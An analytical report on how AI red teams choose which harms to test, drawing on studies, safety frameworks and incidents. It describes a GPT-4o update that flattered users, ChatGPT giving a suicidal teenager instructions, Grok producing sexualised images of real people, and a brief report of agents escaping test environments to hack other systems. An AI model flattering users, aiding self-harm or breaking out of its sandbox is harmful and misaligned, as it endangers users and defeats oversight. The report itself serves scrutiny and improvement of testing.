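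OpenAI's own staff usually set the first priorities, because they know the model and have seen the early results. Outside testers can then narrow the areas to be tested or add to them. Afterwards, staff compare the findings with company policy. If no policy covers a finding, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. Testers can therefore add a new harm to the list of those to test, but only if the company agrees. Ahmad and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

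Microsoft's red team also works from threat models. Bullwinkel and colleagues use one scheme to describe both security and safety risks, which makes it easier to weigh a data leak against a harmful reply.

### Policies, safety frameworks and laws

A harm is much easier to test for once someone has written a rule about it. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which sells red teaming, prepares to test for help with cyberattacks. The company first lists eight kinds of attacker ability and 20 tactics, and then writes scoring rules. Graders rate the request before they read the reply, so that a dangerous answer doesn't make an innocent question look malicious. They then rate how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. They rate a working scanner for security flaws as medium if the request was about the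 user's own software, but as critical if it mentioned a particular victim. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. Rules like these would be much harder to write for a chatbot that slowly makes someone more dependent on it, which is one reason such harms may not get tested.

Since a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies have also published safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nine of the companies track only two to four kinds of risk. The usual ones are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the twelve scored above 10% for committing to look for new kinds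 of risk, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for explaining what they had left out.

OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk in their frameworks, such as whether it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. The homework helper that agrees with pupils' wrong answers would fail most of these, even if millions of pupils used it. The criteria are reasonable for a document about catastrophes, and companies also test for other things, as OpenAI's list of areas shows. But a framework is a public commitment, and a company short of time will probably cut other tests before the ones it has promised.

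The scores measure what companies promise in the documents, so a company with good private practices could score poorly. Anthropic has also replaced the version of its document that the researchers scored.

Two laws give these frameworks more weight. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, which must also cover models they use only internally. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what would count as one. The Californian rule could lead companies to make fewer and vaguer promises, because each specific promise is one more they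 can be fined for breaking.

### What red teamers in China described

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China about how red teaming is done in practice, as opposed to how written procedures prescribe it. The researchers used the first two interviews to improve their questions, so most of their figures come from the other 15, which lasted 46 minutes on average. The interviewees included company staff, contractors, people on government projects and five university researchers. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year.

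Testing usually came late. Eleven interviewees described testing that began after the software was built, and four described testing just before release. By that stage, a serious flaw is expensive to fix and unwelcome to report. One contractor's team got into a weather prediction system and paused the sensors that supplied data to its AI. Managers were furious, he said, and ordered the team to stop. Another contractor said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. These accounts are one-sided, but they suggest that an organisation can narrow a test after it has started without changing the plan.

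Some testers had almost no say in what to look for. At a social media company whose AI wrote comments under users' posts, one tester's four-person team divided up a list of keywords and discussed nothing else. An outside expert testing a government chatbot was given four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether it would repeat them. A cruel or misleading reply that used none of the terms would have passed. An engineer at an online retailer explained the attitude behind this kind of testing. She said regulators were unlikely to single her company out, so it aimed to be the second least compliant in the industry.

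Few of the testers drew on research with users. When interviewers asked whom they were protecting, they gave vague answers, such as teenagers or consumers in general. Some described learning from users. One team's survey found that older people who had once received false information from an AI system, such as a false disaster alert, were unlikely to trust it again. Psychologists advised the makers of a therapy chatbot, but its standard psychological questionnaires confused or annoyed users, so the team shortened them. The psychologists knew about therapy but not about how people behave with a chatbot, so the team still needed to learn that from users.

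Eleven of the 15 had high hopes for automated tools but chose not to rely on them. They called the tools inaccurate, weak or unsuited to their needs, and one said that a person still had to judge some harmful content. They were less suspicious of using automation for wording. One tester needed many more false stories than he had collected from the web, so he had ChatGPT rewrite each one in several ways. His whole team adopted the method.

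Ren and colleagues didn't test the tools, and automated attackers have improved a lot since, so the complaints about accuracy may be out of date. A better attacker still wouldn't help a team that can look only for listed keywords, or one that starts a week before release. The interviews can't show how common these problems are elsewhere, because the researchers recruited partly through interviewees' contacts and the government keyword lists reflect Chinese rules.

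### Harm categories that come with the data

Some testers get their list of harms from a dataset. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 76 people who had worked on datasets of test prompts and interviewed the 22 who accepted. Twelve had created a dataset and ten had reused one. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the study is better evidence about published research than about what companies do.

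Some people reused datasets because they had found few others available when they started, and some because comparing their results fairly with earlier papers meant using the same prompts. But reusing the prompts also meant adopting their categories of harm, which few people questioned. The figure of ten probably understates the reuse, because two of the people counted as creators had taken their harmful requests from AdvBench and BeaverTails, two widely used public collections. One of them noticed that most of the harmful actions in BeaverTails were the same few requests reworded.

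Those who did make choices often relied on their own sense of what mattered. One kept mostly requests for illegal advice because he thought fake news about celebrities was less serious. Another, building a dataset about stigma, asked people for examples and read papers, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. A third removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, the collection used in the 2024 comparison of human and automated attackers, because he disagreed with their labels. Any of these choices could change a model's score, and someone who saw only the score would not know they had been made.

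Nineteen of the 22 people in the study worked only on single-turn exchanges, meaning one message and one reply. Twenty thought of red teaming as a search through all possible prompts, measured mainly by success rate and coverage. Single messages suit that approach because each attempt has a clear end, but they are a poor way to find harms that build up over a conversation. The researchers excluded projects on code and security exploits, where tests often take many steps, so the proportion working only on single-turn exchanges may be lower across the field.

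Most of the 22 people interviewed assessed harm to a general user, without considering groups such as children or older adults. This affects how replies are judged as well as the prompts. A joke about skipping meals may be harmless to most adults but harmful to a 13-year-old with an eating disorder, so a judge can't score the reply properly without knowing who is asking. None of the interviewees had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science.

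Alvarado Garcia and colleagues want researchers to build tests around particular communities and settings, with help from people who know them. This would probably find harms that the standard datasets miss, but it would be slower and the results would be harder to compare. One interviewee had run a contest that produced more than two million chats, far too many for people to read, let alone for specialists in each subject.

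### Arguments over priorities

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) criticises how organisations choose what to test, based on a review of six exercises, mostly by companies, and 104 research papers. Most of the exercises had broad goals, such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour. The organisers hoped this would produce variety, but testers with little time sometimes kept returning to whatever was easiest to provoke. None of the six exercises led to a decision not to release the model. The researchers conclude that offering red teaming as the answer to every worry about AI "verges on security theater".

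They also think that researchers spend too much effort on contested harms. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with harms that almost everyone recognises, such as leaks of private data.

Testing hours are scarce, which is the best argument for a loose brief. A team with three weeks can't define every harm in advance, and a loose brief lets testers follow up whatever looks odd. Feffer and colleagues themselves report that all six exercises found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Testing for contested harms may also be a good use of people's time, since a program can check for a leaked password more easily than for a demeaning joke. Feffer and colleagues also counted bomb-making instructions as contested, because similar information is already public, so some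 of the 69 papers deal with harms many people would call severe.

A team should still be able to explain why it chose its targets. The 2024 review lists questions that organisers might be able to answer in an afternoon, such as how they identified a weakness, why they put it ahead of others and how much risk they would accept.

Gillespie and colleagues make almost the opposite complaint, that plenty of red teaming focuses more on speculative, existential risks than on harms people face now. They compare this to the early days of social media, when companies relied on employees' gut feelings about what to remove and often underestimated harms to women and minorities. Both complaints could be right, because Feffer and colleagues counted research papers, while Gillespie and colleagues write mainly about companies. However, their essay has no new data and doesn't measure how companies divide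 their testing hours.

The best argument for giving severe harms priority draws on Stelling and colleagues, who argue that other industries learned about safety from accidents, but that some AI harms could be irreversible or worldwide, leaving little chance to learn from the first one. This is a strong reason to test for such harms before release. Whether they should come first depends on how likely they are and on what would happen if nobody tested for other harms.

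### Severity and expected harm

Suppose a developer is about to release a health chatbot and has time for only one thorough test. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Harm | Serious injuries per incident | Incidents expected in a year | Injuries expected in a year | Injuries a test would prevent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help with a chemical attack | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| Encouragement of self-harm | 1 | 30 | 30 | 7.5 |
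| Wrong doses of medicine | 0.2 | 500 | 100 | 8.3 |

If the developer ranks the harms by severity, it will test for help with a chemical attack. If it ranks them by expected harm, which is severity multiplied by the expected number of incidents, it will test for wrong doses, and help with a chemical attack will rank last.

The last column shows how many injuries a test before release would prevent, assuming that the test finds the flaw and the developer can fix it. Suppose that, without a test, complaints would reveal the wrong doses after one month and the encouragement of self-harm after three, and that the developer would then fix each problem at once. Testing for wrong doses would then prevent only one month's injuries, or 100 / 12 = 8.3. The first warning of a chemical attack might be the attack itself, so a test would prevent all ten expected injuries, which narrowly returns the attack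 to the top of the ranking.

That result depends on the yearly chance of an attack, which is a guess because there is little past experience to estimate it from. If the chance were one in 1,000 instead of one in 100, a test would prevent only one expected injury, and the attack would drop to last place. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies publishes probability or severity scores for the risks it has identified, so outsiders can't check whether a company has made this calculation or what it assumed.

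The result also depends on users noticing the wrong doses. If they didn't know a dose was wrong, they wouldn't complain, and a test would prevent up to 100 injuries, ten times as many as a test for the attack would. The case for leaving everyday harms until after release is therefore weakest for harms that users can't recognise.

Majumdar and colleagues object to waiting until a model is finished before testing it. They say red teams concentrate on flaws in models and neglect the people, organisations and other software around them. They want red teams to question a project at seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement, beginning with whether the problem needs AI. A red team for the health chatbot might have asked at the start whether the chatbot should discuss doses.

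The best reply is that other methods suit diffuse harms better. A controlled trial can measure whether pupils learn less over a school year, which a tester can't find out in a chat. Interviews with users, audits and monitoring after release also cover much of what Majumdar and colleagues want, and a red team that took on all of it would do most of it badly. Majumdar and colleagues partly agree, since they recommend combining red teaming with other kinds of testing. They also admit that their plan would be hard to coordinate and that methods from computer security may not carry over to AI.

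Their complaint about timing is harder to answer. The contractor whose managers stopped his attack on the weather system had found a flaw in its basic design, which the developers could have fixed more cheaply a year earlier. The argument for other methods also holds only if someone is using them. A company that leaves everyday harms to monitoring should be able to say who does the monitoring and what would make the company act.

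### Who sets the scope when outsiders test

An organisation that hires outside testers can still decide which harms they test. At OpenAI, staff set the priorities that outside testers start from. Feffer and colleagues note that outsiders may be more willing than employees to recommend against a release, but they usually have no power to stop one. A researcher who worked without an agreement with OpenAI told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that the company had cut off his lab's access because its tests broke the terms of use.

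In late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements that go further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, says that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

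These terms protect what assessors may say more than they settle what assessors may look for. OpenAI and each group have to agree on the scope, so the company can keep a subject out by refusing, and assessors can't report on a harm they had no chance to examine. METR's staff at Anthropic may be better placed to notice something nobody asked about, since they can see more of the company's ordinary work. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners get their authority from the law, and a bank can't choose which agency sends them. Anthropic chose METR, and a company that picks its assessors also influences which harms they are likely to recognise.

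Feffer and colleagues recommended in 2024 that red-teaming reports name any important areas the testers knowingly left out. Embedded assessors could also list the subjects the company declined to let them examine. The list would show outsiders what limits the company had set on testing, while revealing no attacks and very little confidential information.

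## Harms that testing missed before release

When a product harms people after release, the harm may have been missing from the test list, testers may have looked for it under conditions unlike those in which it later occurred, or someone may have noticed it and the company released the product anyway. The table considers these three possibilities for four failures and one success.

| Case | Was the harm on the test list? | Did the tests match real use? | Did someone notice beforehand? |
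| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flattering GPT-4o update, 2025 | Not in the release tests | Partly, but they measured what users liked | Yes, and OpenAI released it |
| Suicidal users in long conversations | Yes | Not well enough for very long chats | Staff had raised the general risk |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | Not until October 2025 | No | Yes, from 2020 |
| Sexualised images made with Grok | Only partly, in published tests | No published test of photo editing | Yes, according to former staff |
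| GPT-4o copying users' voices, 2024 | Unclear | Yes, testers talked to it | Yes, and OpenAI acted |

### The flattering update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was strongly sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, fed their anger, and encouraged impulsive plans. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI knew it had a problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

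OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing. Engineers had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for the kinds of replies users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI then ran automated tests of the update on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, but they also included questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff chatted with the model in what the company calls "vibe checks", and a small number of ordinary users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. OpenAI also uses red teams for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product, but it mentions no red teaming of this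 update.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some staff testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Although the company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI relied on the good test results despite the testers' unease and released the version, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

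*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes the testers' concerns as more specific. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the update made it prolong conversations and praise the user too readily. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI, however, writes that hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem informally but never put it in a test report. The difference matters because a named fault that the company's own rules forbid is a good reason to delay a release, while managers can't do much with a feeling that something is off.

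The A/B test measured whether real users liked the model's responses, which was a poor way to detect flattery because people who enjoy it will rate it highly. An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 users would include about 15 such people, too few to noticeably change the average, and many of them might have pressed thumbs-up.

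A program could have tested for sycophancy, since Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, later used one from Anthropic. In an example from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), a user asks which element is missing from a list of the elements in sodium bicarbonate and wrongly suggests nitrogen. The test measures whether a model will give up a correct answer, so a model could pass and still praise a terrible idea for a café. Developers also need to decide what score would stop a release. xAI released both versions of Grok 4.1 even though they gave in 19% and 23% of the time, compared with 7% for Grok 4.

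After withdrawing the update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat faults of personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also planned an extra trial phase for volunteers in some cases. These changes should give testers more influence, but outsiders can't see whether testers' objections have stopped a release since. Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

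### Long conversations and emotional reliance

Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to respond with sympathy. But in August 2025, the company acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that these safeguards worked better in short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentioned suicide, then give an answer that broke its rules many messages later.

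That month, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI over his death. Raine had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and died in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but also discouraged him from telling his family and eventually gave him instructions. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how many of the crises would have happened without a chatbot.

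Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened, because each reply gives the model another chance to fail. If each reply had an independent 0.1% chance of being dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous reply would be about 1% over 10 replies and 63% over 1,000. A tester who stops after 10 replies will rarely see one. Paid testers seldom have time for much more, but Raine's conversations about suicide went on for weeks.

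OpenAI already knew that suicide mattered, so finding this failure took little intuition about harms, but someone had to think of testing much longer conversations. A program could then have played a distressed user for a thousand messages more easily than a person, and without the strain.

The standard tests did not cover emotional reliance, although people at OpenAI had worried about something like it since 2020. The app Replika was then using the company's technology to provide artificial friends, which some users said they needed to cope with depression or suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, asked the underlying model about eating disorders and suicide, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. After an internal debate, OpenAI and Replika stopped working together. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm "was not only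 foreseeable, it was foreseen".

Outside red teamers provided another clue in 2024, when they got early access to ChatGPT's new voice mode. They thanked the chatbot more often than before, and when testing ended they told it "I'll miss you". An automated attacker would not have reacted this way, so only human testers could have provided this clue, though they did so unintentionally.

The voice feature led OpenAI to study users' emotional wellbeing with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month. Voice mode made no difference, but the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average. The red teamers' attachment was therefore a sign of a real problem, though voice may not have caused it. Heavy use may not have caused it either, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more.

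On October 27, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies that don't involve suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. This was about five years after Krueger's experiment and six months after the flattering update. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, each group has about 1.2 million people, though the two overlap.

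OpenAI then ran the new tests on the model it had been using in August. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of replies that did not break its policies:

| Test | August 2025 model | October 2025 model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

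The August model did far worse on the two subjects without a standard test. This is consistent with companies fixing what they measure, but low initial scores were almost guaranteed because OpenAI had built the tests from cases its models handled badly. The company warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The automated judge may also have overstated the improvement. When clinicians compared the October model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations, they found 39% to 52% fewer unsuitable replies. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so more human judges wouldn't remove all the uncertainty.

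OpenAI now also tests long conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong, and it reported that its latest models in October 2025 were over 95% reliable in longer conversations. That month, though, the psychiatrist Nina Vasan, whose Stanford lab had helped test GPT-5, told The New York Times that the model still couldn't detect harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI has since extended its tests to risks that become clear only across separate conversations. It reports that a new safeguard improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant.

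### Sexualised images of real people

In December 2025, xAI built image editing into the social network X, so users could ask its chatbot, Grok, to alter photos of real people. Many asked it to undress women or put them in sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from December 29, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, said he was not aware of any "naked underage images", a narrower category than the sexualised images of children in the nonprofit's estimate.

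xAI's published tests were mainly about other things. For the November model card, xAI sent Grok 4.1 several thousand forbidden requests in six languages, each as a single message, and the model answered 5% to 7% of them. The company had filters for several subjects, including child sexual abuse material, but reported results only for the biology and chemistry filters. It reported no test of image editing. Since the card covers a language model, xAI may have tested its image tools without publishing the results. It also admitted that a mistake in its earlier cards had left out every prompt that wasn't in English.

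xAI (2025) updated its safety framework on December 30, one day after the start of those 11 days. The framework covers malicious use and loss of control, with a focus on catastrophes such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It does not mention sexual images. It does describe watching how the public uses Grok on X as a way to spot risks and respond rapidly.

Public monitoring can reveal problems that no tester thought of, but it works much better for some harms than for others. If Grok explained a step in making a weapon, xAI might have time to act before anyone built one, but much of the harm from a sexualised picture of a real person happens as soon as the picture appears. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that on January 14, more than two weeks after the surge began, xAI announced a block on editing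 real people into revealing clothing.

People had warned about this kind of abuse beforehand. RAINN, an American group that campaigns against sexual violence, objected to an earlier Grok feature in *Grok's "Spicy" AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that safety teams at X repeatedly told management that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people. The article's accounts come largely from anonymous former staff, and neither company answered the reporters' detailed questions.

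One person who worked on Grok's image generator had often seen requests to undress people since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Musk suggested that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes make Grok do something unexpected, but if the estimate is roughly right, users didn't need a jailbreak. Any tester could have found the flaw by making the request in plain words, either by hand or with a short script.

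Dividing the work between two companies probably made the harm easier to ignore. xAI tested the model, while X had to assess the risks of its platform under European law. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a low risk. She argues that Grok belonged in the reports either as part of X's service or as a related system. Siddiqui and colleagues report that safety staff at X also had trouble working out which xAI team to contact.

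Regulators have yet to decide whether X broke the law. The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's features. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, was still open on October 14 and now focuses on illegal content.

xAI had already promised more testing once. After Grok posted antisemitic messages in 2025, the company told members of Congress that it was adding checks before release to prevent similar incidents, Jewish Insider reported. Those checks evidently didn't prevent a different kind of incident. More recently, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports that the model complied with none of the requests in a child safety test that uses several messages per conversation. The card also covers self-harm in longer conversations, but it lists no test of image editing. In June 2026,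 IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described such pictures on Grok's own website, though some of them may have been old.

### Agents that left their test environments

Testing can also cause harm. In December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Test lists mostly cover harms to the public after release, so they can easily leave out harms during the test. An agent may also be more dangerous during testing, because testers sometimes remove its safeguards to see what it can do. Before testing starts, someone has to try to break out of the test environment. Security specialists and automated tools can both do much of that work.

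### A copied voice

Outside testers caught GPT-4o copying users' voices while talking to it as customers later would, and OpenAI acted on what they found.

The flattering update to the same model a year later was harder to act on than the copied voice, which anyone could recognize as a fault by listening to a recording. The staff who disliked the update had no comparable evidence and no score to set against the A/B results. They could have asked the old and new versions about a hundred bad business ideas and counted how often each one approved, which would have been much harder to overrule than a hunch.

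### Hindsight and hunches

People know that testers felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update only because the update failed. If the same testers had also felt uneasy about most of the harmless updates, their warning would have been very weak evidence of a problem. This one case therefore doesn't show that companies should trust their testers' feelings.

In a hypothetical example, a company prepares 100 updates, five of them harmful, and testers feel uneasy about four of those five. How useful their unease is depends on how often harmless updates worry them too.

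| Share of harmless updates that worry testers | Harmless updates flagged | Chance that a flagged update is harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | About 5 | 46% |
| 20% | 19 | 17% |
| 50% | About 48 | 8% |

OpenAI hasn't published the figures that would show which row is closest to the truth. Even a 17% chance of serious harm could justify a week's delay for more tests, because a delay does little harm compared with upsetting hundreds of millions of users. That same chance would be a weaker reason to cancel an update.

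The version that OpenAI restored is a reason to be cautious about relying on testers' feelings. It dated from March 2025, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the "last couple of" updates, including that one, had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report no objection from testers before its release. The testers may have missed the sycophancy because the model's tone had changed gradually, or they may have objected without anyone telling the reporters.

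The testers who felt uneasy about the April update were judging what was in front of them rather than using intuition to decide where to look next. Their reaction is evidence that people can be useful judges of a fault nobody has defined, but it is weak evidence on whether they search better than a program. Krueger's experiment in 2020 is closer to an example of choosing what to probe, since she saw how people were using Replika and tested the subjects that worried her.

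Famous failures are also a poor sample because they leave out harms that nobody has noticed yet and warnings that led a company to quietly cancel a product. People's memories of events change once they know the outcome, and both OpenAI and its former employees have reasons to describe what happened in a particular way.

To get better evidence, a company could ask its testers before each release to list the problems they expect and estimate how likely each one is. An automated system could make its own list from the same model. Six months later, someone who didn't know which list was which could compare both with the problems users had reported.
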